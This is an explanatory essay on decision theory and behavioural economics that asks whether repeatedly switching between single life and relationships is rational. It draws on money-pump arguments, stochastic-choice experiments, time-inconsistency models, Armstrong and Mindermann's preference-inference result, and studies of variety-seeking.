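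Elster asks why society should measure justice by the satisfaction of people's wants if their circumstances have already shaped those wants. When somebody keeps the grapes from the fox, he thinks he loses nothing, but only because he had already given up on them. The same doubt applies to a man with counteradaptive wants. Giving him a relationship satisfies his current want, but it also replaces the lack that produced that want with a new one. Unlike Colin, he may know exactly what each life is like, so correcting his forecast wouldn't stop him from switching.

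The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), describes people with "anti-adaptive" preferences, who come to value what they have less and what they gave up more. Such a person can make a series of moves, each an improvement by their tastes at the time, and end up where they started. So the man may truthfully report that every move felt like an improvement and still have gained nothing overall. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker presents a theorem that improvements never run in a circle if and only if preferences are adaptive, which in his sense includes fixed preferences.

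But von Weizsäcker also says that such a person sees change as an advantage in itself, which sounds more like a stable want for alternation than a defect. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he discusses ordinary variety, such as wanting fish after several days of meat. Such preferences look fixed again if an economist measures consumption over periods long enough to cover the whole cycle.

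Over a full cycle of four days, Ruth nets 24 by moving and, once a place has gone stale, nothing by staying. Colin nets 4 by moving and 12 by staying. Counting the whole cycle keeps the observer from mistaking the pleasure of arriving for the value of the arrangement, which is easy to do when a man has just fallen in love.

### The money pump and the fast-swap test

The money pump is the standard example of switching that cannot pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time a better title costs only a little salary. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She starts with A, and the dean proceeds as follows:

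1. He offers her C in place of A. She prefers C, so she slips him $20.
2. He offers her B in place of C. She prefers B and pays another $20.
3. He offers her A in place of B. She prefers A and pays a third $20.

She now holds the contract she came in with and has $60 less, and the dean is already nodding towards C again.

The couple who undress and dress again every evening might also pay a cent for each change, but they would have their evening in between, while the candidate made all her swaps before she had taught a single class. An observer can test for this difference by offering paid swaps so fast that the person has no time to enjoy either option, since only someone who keeps paying under those conditions is a money pump.

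Ruth is not a money pump. After two days at the cottage she will pay 4 to go to the flat, but she will refuse to pay another 4 to go straight back, because the flat is at its best and the cottage can't be worth more. Whether Colin is one depends on how soon he is disappointed. If any place looks like a 3 as soon as he arrives, he will pay for every swap until his money runs out. If disappointment takes two days to set in, he will turn down the quick return and pass the test, though his ordinary moves still cost him 2 a day compared with staying. Switching may still be a bad idea for someone who passes, because the test only rules out being a money pump.

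People can swap plans in a minute, even though they can't end and restart a relationship that fast. A friend could give the man a slip of paper with a plan for his next six months, and let him exchange it for another at £1 per swap during one afternoon. Only the last slip would count. There should be three slips, for living alone, seeing someone at weekends and living together, because preferences can't form a circle with only two options. If he pays to swap through all three and ends up with the slip he started with, the pleasures of each life can't explain his swaps, because he hasn't had any of them yet.

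If he reverses his choice once in the afternoon, he may simply have changed his mind, or he may be paying for fun or to humour his friend. The offers should therefore continue for several rounds, at a price he would notice. Asking him what he thinks he is buying would also help.

### Escaping the pump

A person with circular preferences may refuse the swaps because they foresee where the swaps lead. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the dean's simplest scheme. If only the last swap costs money and the candidate knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. If she held B, she would pay to exchange it for A. Accepting B would therefore leave her with A minus the bribe, and she prefers C to that. So she takes C when he offers it, refuses B, and pays nothing.

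The dean can still get money from her, despite her foresight, by asking for it first. She can pay him $20 now and keep A with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that as well, he will offer to swap A for C. She reasons backwards again. At the last offer she would take C over A, so turning down B would mean getting C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A to B even when A costs her $20. So she pays to keep A, though she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

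She might still escape by following a rule never to make a choice that could lead to a result she wouldn't pick from the full list. Nobody would pick "A minus $20" from a list that includes A, so under this rule she would refuse the first payment. Gustafsson replies that her preferences still make refusing irrational, and he constructs another money pump, using gambles over the three options, that works on people who follow the rule. He also rejects the idea that she could resolve to turn down every offer and stick to it. Describing the contracts in finer detail would help her too, with the same drawbacks as in Herb's case.

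Gustafsson argues that if a set of preferences would force a person into an irrational choice in some possible situation, then those preferences are irrational everywhere, so his argument doesn't need anyone to actually meet such a dean. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm. An observer who wants to know whether the man is worse off needs different evidence, because the man's preferences might be irrational without ever harming him. Gustafsson also requires the victim to know in advance what choices they face, since losing to somebody better informed need not be irrational. Colin doesn't know what his two places are worth, so his losses don't make him a money pump in this strict sense.

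### The whole-history test

In *What rationality is*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2020) calls a person's choices rational if any outcome they reach through a series of decisions is one they would have chosen from all the options available at the start. He illustrates the failure with a drinker who would ideally like one glass of wine at a party, but who prefers more to less in any choice between two amounts. The host offers a glass and, to anyone who accepts, a second. The drinker ends up with none or two, even though one was available. If the host had offered beforehand to limit them to one, a drinker with foresight would have agreed.

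Ahmed uses this standard to defend refusing the first trade in a money pump. Alice has circular preferences among A, B and C, and she starts with A. On each of three mornings, starting on Monday, a trader offers to swap A for C, C for B or B for A for 1 cent. If she reasons backwards as Gustafsson recommends, she accepts every time and ends up with A, 3 cents poorer. But suppose that, given the full list of possible results, she would be happy with any except that one. If she accepts on Monday, she could still end up with it. If she refuses, only two trades remain, and she finds all their possible results acceptable. So she refuses, and Ahmed sees nothing irrational in her preferences or her choice.

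The two philosophers disagree about what a person should compare at each step. Gustafsson has Alice predict what she will do later and then choose between the two results she can foresee. Ahmed has her consider all the results still open to her and ask which are acceptable. Ahmed's standard is weaker and permits some circular preferences that Gustafsson calls irrational. Its practical advantage is that anyone who fails it can see the fault, because their own choices alone have led them to something they would have rejected.

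The same standard explains what goes wrong for the self-torturer, an imaginary person Ahmed discusses. Every week for 100 weeks, he can accept $10,000 for an increase in pain too small to notice. Each offer looks good, so he accepts them all and ends up a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen at the start. Similarly, a man who has ended six relationships may have had a decent reason each time and still have a history he would have turned down.

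To apply the test to him, an observer can describe several whole histories, including their drawbacks, and ask which he would choose. One might be ten years with his usual number of relationships, break-ups and lonely months. Others might be ten years alone, ten years with one partner, and ten years in which he switches half as often. The histories have to cover the same length of time and should include the dull parts.

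Ruth would choose to alternate, at 6 a day, over settling at 0. Colin would reject his own history even before anyone corrected his forecast. When he is at the flat, he expects 3 there and 10 at the cottage, so he wants to move to the cottage once and stay there. By his own figures, continued alternation would average only 4.5. He means each move to be his last, whereas Ruth knows she will be back, so an observer can ask Colin on the day he leaves whether he expects to return.

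Ahmed's main definition covers cases in which the outcome depends only on what the person chooses. The man can't be sure that a partner will stay for ten years, so the histories should describe what is likely to happen, including some bad luck. He should also answer once while single and once while in a relationship. If he rejects the alternating history both times, but chooses to settle down when he is single and to live alone when he is not, he is probably comparing the life he has with a hopeful picture of the other.

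The result also depends on which histories are compared. If Ruth could choose only between settling down and moving every five days, she would pick the five-day schedule, at 4.2 a day, and an observer might conclude that it suited her. But the two-day schedule, which was left off the list, would give her 1.8 a day more.

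## Analyse the record of choices, and know what it cannot show

The man has chosen between his two lives perhaps a dozen times, and each time he was older and had a different partner in mind. Experimenters can ask a volunteer exactly the same question many times in one afternoon, and most people still change their answers. An observer needs to know why, because the man's reversals might have the same cause.

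### Asking the same question again

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. The roll of a four-sided die determined how many tokens each lottery paid, and each token was worth five cents. In one question, the first lottery paid 10 tokens on two faces and 90 on the other two, while the second paid 32, 45, 45 and 56. The researchers called questions like this one hard because neither lottery was clearly better, and they called questions easy when one was.

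The students first answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between. Nobody had warned them about the repeats, and 90% gave different answers to the same question at least once. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row. This time the researchers told them about the repeats in advance, but 71% still varied their answers. Nearly all the variation was in the hard questions. In the first part, the students could sometimes pay one token to have the computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did this at least once.

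Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions in a row to separate three explanations for varying answers. People's preferences may shift with mood and circumstances, as in a random utility model. Their preferences may stay the same, but they make mistakes in working them out. Or they may vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva expected only deliberate randomizers to vary their answers in a row, because moods seldom change within a few seconds and somebody who has just worked out an answer has no reason to work it out again. Response times were consistent with this reasoning. The median student spent seven seconds on a hard question the first time and two seconds on each repeat, about as long as it took to move the mouse.

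By this reasoning, 49 of the 80 students were deliberate randomizers, because they varied their answers in both parts of the experiment. Another 18 varied their answers only when the repeats were far apart, and five never did. The researchers also asked the students to explain their answers. Of 52 who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row, 41 (79%) said they had done it deliberately, usually to hedge. Six said they had changed their minds, and one was indifferent.

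Hedging is an odd reason, because the computer picked just one round from these parts to pay out. If it picked one of three rounds in which a student had chosen lottery A twice and lottery B once, she would play only one lottery, with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. To see the appeal of such a mix, suppose the man can't decide between two ways of valuing his life. On one, being single is worth 10 and a relationship is worth 2, and on the other the numbers are reversed. If he is cautious and judges every option by its worse number, each life is worth 2 to him. But a fair coin toss between them is worth 6 on both valuations, so he would rather toss the coin. Agranov and Ortoleva use a model of this kind, which departs from standard expected utility theory. The students who broke that theory's rules in Allais's choices were also somewhat more likely to vary their answers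 to questions repeated in a row, with a correlation of 0.22.

Three short follow-up experiments also repeated each question three times in a row, and some participants again varied their answers. When the stakes were ten times higher, 13 of 26 students did so. So did 16 of 47 who chose between payments on different dates, and 24 of 57 who chose how to divide money among three people.

### Noise near indifference

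Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, think that noise explains most inconsistency of this kind. In the usual random utility model, a person picks x over y when

u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0

where u(x) and u(y) are the steady values of the two options and ε is a random disturbance. If x is far better than y, the disturbance rarely changes the choice. If x is only slightly better, it often does. People should therefore be least consistent when they are nearly indifferent.

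Agranov and Ortoleva had considered this and reported that differences in value explained little once they had separated the hard questions from the easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that separating the questions this way already divides them by difference in value. The average payouts of the two lotteries were never more than 7.25 tokens apart in the hard questions and at least 15 apart in the easy ones. The hard questions had also come from a pilot study, where people answered them slowly and split almost evenly between the lotteries, which are both signs of near-indifference.

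To fill the gap between hard and easy pairs of lotteries, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs, including 30 new ones, and presented each pair four times with other pairs in between. In 81% of cases, the student made the same choice all four times. The average student was inconsistent on half of the hard pairs, 16% of the new ones and 1.5% of the easy ones.

The same students could then mix the lotteries openly. For each pair, they chose an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. An urn with three balls for A and one for B gave them a 75% chance of A. If their earlier inconsistency had been an attempt to get the mixture they wanted, a student who chose that urn should have picked A in three of the four earlier repeats. Students chose a mixed urn 945 times, and its proportions matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those cases.

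That is a demanding standard, since a student who tossed a fair coin at each repeat would have picked each lottery exactly twice only six times in sixteen. If every student had randomized independently in the proportions of the urn they later chose, about 41% of cases would have matched. But in 581 of the 945 cases, or 61%, the student picked the same lottery all four times, which independent randomizers would have done about 25% of the time. Many students who liked a mixture when they saw one had evidently not been trying to produce it beforehand.

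People didn't often pay to randomize, either. In another experiment, 221 people online took a coin flip 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost something. The 4.5% is a share of occasions, so it isn't comparable with the 29% in Los Angeles, which is the share of people who ever paid for a coin. The comparable figure is 25%, since 56 of the 221 paid at least once. Both experiments suggest that roughly a quarter of people will sometimes pay for a coin flip.

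Their explanations differ more. Of the 198 online participants who noticed that questions were repeated, 167 said they had tried to be consistent. Ten of the other 31 mentioned hedging. The warning may explain the difference from the 79% in Los Angeles, because people who are told they will get the same question three times may well think they are supposed to vary their answers.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes randomize on purpose when someone makes the option obvious, but they reject this as the main explanation of inconsistency between scattered repeats, and their evidence is good. The explanation for inconsistent answers given in a row is still open to dispute. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person's random disturbance stays the same for a few seconds, but they acknowledge that a model with a new disturbance for every answer would also fit their results.

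The simple noise model also has trouble explaining answers to a question that offered 98 tokens for certain or 103 tokens for certain. The two are worth nearly the same, so noise should often have led people to take the 98, but almost nobody did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that models in which a person's taste for risk varies can explain this, since no taste for risk makes 98 tokens better than 103.

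If the man behaves like these volunteers, he is most likely to reverse his choice when he values his two lives almost equally. It would then be a mistake to read much into any single move. It would also be a mistake to conclude that he wants variety, unless he would choose a mixture if offered one.

### The length of each stay

Unlike a list of lottery choices, a list of the man's moves has to alternate. Once he has left a relationship he is single, so his next move can only be into another one. We therefore can't tell from the order of the moves whether he wants them to alternate.

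The time between moves is more informative. If he has a one in twelve chance of leaving his present state each month, however long he has been in it, his stays will average twelve months but vary widely, with about 23% ending within three months and 12% lasting more than two years. A man who grows tired of each state, or who misses the other one more and more, would have fewer very short stays and fewer very long ones. If the stays in a long record are all of similar length, his wish to move probably grows the longer he stays.

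What is building up could still be a mistake, since Colin's wrong forecast makes him move every two days, as regularly as Ruth does. The man has less control over his timing than they do, because a partner may leave him or he may not find one when he wants to. An observer should therefore judge the pattern only from the moves he chose, and most lives contain rather few of those.

### Rankings that change from day to day

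With three or more options, a record can sometimes show that a person's choices can't all come from orderly preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) with a story about two academic advisers. Each time Jim, a student, meets his adviser, he offers her a choice of two places. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the business library (B) two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop (C) two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Jim concludes that her preferences are circular and considers moving to his friend Bob's adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, which looks much more sensible.

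Jim's adviser then explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Places from nearest to farthest | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Her ranking is orderly every day, and each column still comes out two to one, as Jim observed. The circle appears only when he adds up the days. The same thing can happen when people vote. Three voters with these rankings would, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, although none of them has circular preferences.

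Bob's adviser can't give an explanation of this kind. If he ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, then he must do both at once at least 80% of the time. Whenever he does both, an orderly ranking also puts A above C. He should therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time, and he does so only 70% of the time. In general, if somebody's choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, then

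P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

where P stands for the proportion of times the person makes that choice. The same must hold with the three letters in any other order. For Bob's adviser the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which breaks the limit. For Jim's adviser it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just meets it. A common older test, which looks only at which option wins the majority in each pair, would have condemned Jim's adviser and passed Bob's.

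Regenwetter and colleagues applied the stricter test to an experiment by Amos Tversky, published in 1969, that many researchers cite as proof that people have intransitive preferences. Tversky had picked eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices, and he asked each to compare five gambles in pairs, 20 times per pair. Six of the eight broke the limit at least slightly, but only one broke it by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter's team then ran a similar experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students who had not been selected in this way. Only two of the 54 resulting records broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations, the test rejected 77% of records generated by choice probabilities outside the limit, so it was able to detect violations.

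Passing the test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are orderly. Someone could rank the three places in a circle every day, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A on two days out of three and the reverse on the third, and have the same record as Jim's adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data, but favour transitive ones as the simpler explanation.

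Failing the test doesn't prove the opposite, either, because the model behind it doesn't allow for mistakes. Bob's adviser might always prefer A to B to C but choose wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. That pattern would be strange, since A and C are the furthest apart in his ranking and should be the hardest to confuse, but ruling it out requires an argument about errors.

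The test doesn't work on the man's two states because two options can't form a circle. An observer could instead use the three arrangements from the paid-swap test: living alone, seeing someone at weekends and living together. Every few weeks, the man would say which of each pair he wanted. If he failed the test badly and consistently, that would be evidence of something other than changing moods.

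The statistics also assume that one answer doesn't influence the next, which is why the experimenters put other gambles between the repeats. A man who wants alternation breaks that assumption, because what he wants now depends on what he had last. The observer therefore has to include the recent past in the description of each option, as the earlier rule requires, and compare only answers given after similar histories. This requires a lot of data. The 18 students made 818 choices each, far more than anyone gets to make about starting a relationship.

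### Plans that people go back on

Some records include plans as well as choices. The man may announce in January that he will stay single until the end of the year, then be living with somebody by June. People often take such a reversal as proof of inconsistency over time, meaning that he wants one thing for June when it is far off and another when it arrives, though nothing relevant has changed.

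An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen is the standard example. When people chose a snack a week ahead, about 50% chose a healthy one. When the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about 20% did. Most of those who changed their minds switched to an unhealthy snack, which seems to show that they gave in to temptation.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that perfectly consistent people could produce the same figures. Suppose that on 80% of days a person likes the unhealthy snack better by 1. On the other 20% she has already eaten too much, and the unhealthy snack is worse for her by 5. If she has to choose before she knows what kind of day it will be, the unhealthy snack has an average advantage of

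0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

so she sensibly plans to have the healthy one. When the day comes she knows how she feels, and 80% of the time she takes the unhealthy one. She has no weakness of will. Her plan protected her against a rare bad outcome, and on most days that outcome doesn't arise.

To match the experiment, suppose 38% of people are in her position and the other 62% already know a week ahead how they will feel. All of the first group and 20% of the second plan a healthy snack, which makes 50% of everyone. On the day, 20% of people take the healthy snack. About 30% switch from healthy to unhealthy, and nobody switches the other way.

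The man's year could work the same way. Perhaps in most Junes he would mildly prefer to be in a relationship, but in one June out of five he is so busy at work that a relationship would be a disaster. He would then be right to plan on staying single, even though he would also be right to change his mind four years out of five.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this kind of defence is nearly always available. Their main theorem concerns single-peaked preferences, which means the options lie along a line and the person likes them less the further they are from a favourite. Someone who would ideally see a partner three evenings a week, and who likes two evenings more than one and four more than five, has single-peaked preferences. Preferences over only two options are always single-peaked. They prove that when an observer knows how the person ranked all the options in advance, the record rules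 out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options reverses the planned one every time. If the observer knows only part of the planned ranking, a longer chain of such conflicts can also rule it out.

With two options, choices show which one a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose somebody goes back on a plan 99 times out of 100 and gains 1 each time. The plan still made sense if keeping to it on the remaining occasion saves them from a loss of more than 99. Few people would believe in a loss that large where snacks are concerned, but that judgement relies on knowledge about snacks that the record of choices doesn't contain.

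The uncertainty is just as serious when economists try to measure how biased somebody is. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a worker who plans to split a task equally between two days but does 45% of it, on average, when the first day arrives. Economists describe the bias with β, the weight the worker gives to later effort compared with effort now. A β of 1 means no bias, and a lower one means the worker favours the present. The same behaviour gives estimates of β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on how quickly the effort becomes more burdensome and what the worker learns between making the plan and starting work.

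There is also evidence that people's circumstances shift this much. Strack and Taubinsky cite a field experiment on food deliveries that twice measured the same people's tendency to switch to less healthy food. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explained only about 4% to 11% of the variation in their revisions. The rest came from things that changed, such as appetite or new information.

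The theorem's exception matters for the man because he may be like Colin, whose plans to stay put fail every time. A consistent person with accurate expectations would not keep making such plans. Strack and Taubinsky define time consistency so that it requires accurate expectations, so this kind of record shows that something is wrong, but not whether the person forecasts badly or gives in to the moment. If the man begins every relationship meaning it to last and always ends it himself, that is stronger evidence against him than the switching alone.

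Several failures in a row may not show that he would leave every time. If each of his relationships had a 20% chance of lasting, he would still have about a 26% chance of leaving six in a row, and the probability would fall below 5% only at 14 in a row. Observers also notice such a man only because he keeps switching. Others who made equally hopeful plans have settled down by now, and nobody asks whether their preferences are inconsistent.

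### Commitment contracts and stable prices

An obvious remedy is to offer people a commitment contract, which makes them pay for going back on a plan or prevents them from doing so. Somebody who expects to be tempted might sign one, but the consistent snack eater would refuse. With her freedom, she gains 1 on four days out of five and takes the healthy snack on the fifth, so that freedom is worth 0.8 to her on average.

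Someone who does give in to temptation might also refuse the contract. Suppose that on 60% of days a second person takes the unhealthy snack although, by her own calmer judgement, it is worse than the healthy one by 0.2. On another 20% of days it really is better by 1, so she takes it, and on the remaining 20% it is worse by 5, so she doesn't. If she had to choose in advance, she would choose the healthy snack, but on the day she takes the unhealthy one 80% of the time. With the freedom to choose on the day, she loses 0.12 on average through temptation and gains 0.2 through real enjoyment, so she refuses the contract. Her plans, choices and refusal are the same as the consistent person's.

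Such contracts are a poor guide for other reasons too. Someone who is tempted but doesn't realise it sees no need for one, and some people sign by mistake. Strack and Taubinsky mention a study in which people who wanted commitment did tend to show more bias towards the present, so data on contracts can narrow the possible explanations. The data still don't single one out, because the observer doesn't know what the person expected or learned between the plan and the choice.

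It helps to measure preferences against a good whose value stays the same from the plan to the choice. Money that arrives much later is often suitable, because hunger today doesn't change what a dollar will be worth next year. If people say how much of that money they would give up for each snack, the observer learns how strongly they want it, which a choice alone doesn't show.

In an example from Strack and Taubinsky, a person planning ahead would give up $1 of later money to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack and a 20% chance that she would pay $5 for the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth

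0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20

more to her than the unhealthy one. A consistent person who knew these chances would have offered 20 cents in advance. This person offered a dollar, so she values the unhealthy snack more when it is in front of her than she did when she made the plan.

Nobody can sensibly put a price on a whole relationship this way, and a break-up may change the man's rent and so what money is worth to him. Pricing single weekends would be easier. While he is seeing someone, he could say every Monday how much of next year's money he would give up to spend the coming weekend with her instead of alone, and answer again on Saturday morning. Some of the offers should be real, so that he has a reason to answer carefully. Suppose his Monday answers average £30 in favour of her company, and his Saturday answers average £10 in favour of being alone. Changing moods can't explain that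 gap, because a man who understood his moods would have allowed for them on Monday. If the two averages agree, he could cancel half of his weekends with her and still be consistent.

The method works only if money is worth the same to him on both days and his answers cover enough weekends for good and bad luck to even out. A gap between the averages, like Colin's failed plans, could come from a bad forecast or from giving in to a momentary temptation.

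### Goals and mistakes

Better prices and longer records help only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they prove that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out that person's goals from behaviour alone.

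They divide the explanation of behaviour into a goal and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the goal into actions, including all the person's mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that leads from one to the other. The proof takes one line, because a planner is allowed to ignore the goal and produce the observed behaviour regardless. All the following explanations fit the man's moves:

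| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| His two states to take turns | He chooses well |
| A lasting relationship | He panics and leaves whenever he has one |
| To do whatever he in fact does | He always takes the most rewarding step at once |
| To avoid whatever he in fact does | He always takes the least rewarding step |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine |

Most people would find the last three explanations silly, but preferring simple explanations does not exclude them if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Any explanation of the man's behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, and adding "and that is what he wants" or "and he wants nothing" takes only a few more lines of program. So the silly explanations are never much longer than the shortest explanation.

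The result about opposite goals is a bigger problem. If you reverse the goal in any explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it aims for the worst result instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a man who wants alternation and is good at getting it from one who hates alternation and always chooses the option he likes least.

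These results hold only for a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a sensible account of somebody's mistakes has to contain a lot of detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that nobody has yet found a simple method for identifying mistakes.

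Later discussion has focused on this conjecture, which is much weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is complicated whatever produces it, so a sensible explanation of the man may be long and still be the shortest way to generate his behaviour. To show that simplicity favours the wrong explanation, someone would have to find a shorter way to generate the same behaviour that avoids the sensible explanation. The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists every event, and could complain that the real laws are complicated and not yet fully known. Yet most scientists still expect simplicity to help them find the laws, so the sensible explanation of the man may also turn out to be among the simplest. Even then, its mirror image, with goal and planner both reversed, would be almost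 as simple.

Looking at how somebody reaches a decision can help when the decision itself doesn't show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in the game. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and judge from his confidence that he has the winning cards. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but her reasoning is about the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second.

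Something similar could be true of the man. Before he leaves a relationship, he may be thinking about how long it has lasted, a quarrel the night before, or an idea of single life that leaves out the lonely days. Each of these thoughts suggests a different explanation, and none of them appears in a list of when his relationships began and ended.

An observer will usually have to ask the man what he was thinking about, and his answer is behaviour too. The proof also covers that answer, because there is always some planner that makes a person lie, or misdescribe their own wants, in a way that fits the record. The observer therefore has to assume something that no record can establish, such as that people mostly don't aim at what they hate, or that a calm and detailed answer is usually sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think everybody relies on them, since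 people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes from behaviour and often reach the same verdict. Writing the assumptions down before questioning the man is worthwhile, because someone who disagrees with the verdict can then see whether they disagree about him or about people in general.

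## Measure how the person fares when switching and when staying

If switching serves the man, he should do better with it than without it. An observer can ask him every few days how he is doing and record the answers next to the list of his moves. The useful measures are his enjoyment at the time, his later memory of the whole period, his distress, and his satisfaction over a stretch that covers several moves. The table shows roughly what to expect if alternation improves his life, as it does Ruth's, and what to expect if he keeps moving because of a bad forecast, as Colin does.

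| Measure | Alternation improves his life | He keeps forecasting badly |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment at the time | Rises after each move and fades as the stay goes on | Soon falls short of what he expected |
| Memory of the period | Fond | Possibly just as fond |
| Distress | Mostly confined to the weeks around a move | Comes back in both states |
| Satisfaction over several moves | Higher than in a similar period of staying | Lower than in a similar period of staying |

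Memory is the odd one out because people can remember a varied period fondly even if they enjoyed it less at the time.

### Songs people chose but did not enjoy more

The traditional explanation of variety-seeking is satiation, the idea that people switch when they have had enough of one thing and will now enjoy another more. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, tested this by measuring enjoyment directly, which earlier researchers had not tried. In five experiments, people listened to short clips of classic rock songs and rated them as they went along.

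In the first experiment in Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein's *Is variety the spice of life?* (2011), people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and their pleasure had clearly faded after the sixth play. Mixing in the song they liked least kept them from tiring of the favourite over a long sequence. The second experiment tested whether a good song sounds better after a bad one. People enjoyed a song no more after a worse one than after silence or a better one.

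In the last experiment, people chose for themselves. Brown and Feinberg (2004) report the figures in *A Variety of Effects*, their re-analysis of the data. Each of 59 people first rated 12 songs, then made ten choices from a menu of three and ten from a menu of six. The longer menu added three songs from near the bottom of the person's ranking, which the experimenters expected nobody to pick.

| Song's rank on the menu | Chosen from three | Average rating out of 100 | Chosen from six | Average rating out of 100 |
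|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 81 | 35.3% | 82 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 64 | 25.8% | 68 |
| 3 | 20.9% | 39 | 16.0% | 42 |
| 4 | – | – | 8.7% | 29 |
| 5 | – | – | 7.5% | 19 |
| 6 | – | – | 6.7% | 19 |

Even with only three songs to choose from, people picked a song they rated 39 a fifth of the time, when they could have picked one they rated 81. With six songs, they enjoyed themselves less overall, and 38 of the 59 people picked the worst song available at least once.

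They might still have been right to leave the favourite alone for a while, since 81 is its average over the times they chose it, and it might have dropped if they had played it ten times running. Ratner and colleagues found that people had not tired of their top songs. Brown and Feinberg's statistical model does show ratings falling from the second hearing onwards, but it also shows that the more often people had heard a song, the more likely they were to choose it again. Somebody trying to avoid boredom would do the opposite. Brown and Feinberg think the longer menu simply distracted people from their favourites.

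They also estimate that people rated the same song about 12 points higher when they had picked it from six songs instead of three. The raw averages in the table differ by only one to four points, so this estimate depends heavily on their correction for which songs people chose.

The experiments on memory used sequences with more or fewer of the less-liked songs. People enjoyed the less varied sequences more at the time, whether the sequences were short or long. Afterwards, they still preferred the less varied ones if the sequences were short, but remembered the varied ones more favourably if they were longer. Chen Xing's *Notes on Ratner et al (1999)* suggests that this could sustain the habit of choosing variety, since the good memory of one varied sequence encourages people to choose another.

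That would help to explain how a man like Colin can go on making the same mistake for years. A decade with three love affairs and two spells of freedom gives him more to look back on than a decade with one partner, whichever he enjoyed more at the time. If an observer asks him only at the end, his answer may favour switching for that reason alone. The experiments show that people can switch even when they enjoy the result less. But they don't show how often people do this in their lives, because a three-minute song is very different from a marriage and switching didn't disrupt the participants' lives as leaving a partner would.

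### Planning more variety than one later wants

Asking the man in advance has its own difficulty, because people who plan several choices at once plan a lot of variety, as Itamar Simonson found in 1990. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes his experiment, in which people received one snack on each of three days. Of those who chose all three beforehand, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose on the day. Simonson and Russell Winer later found the same pattern in household shopping. Families making large purchases of yogurt often included unusual flavours that they never bought separately.

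Read and Loewenstein repeated the snack experiment with 378 students whose classes met once a week. Of the 56 students who chose in advance under the standard procedure, 25 picked three different snacks, compared with 3 of the 41 who chose week by week. The researchers later asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. With six snacks on offer, random changes of mind would mostly have increased variety.

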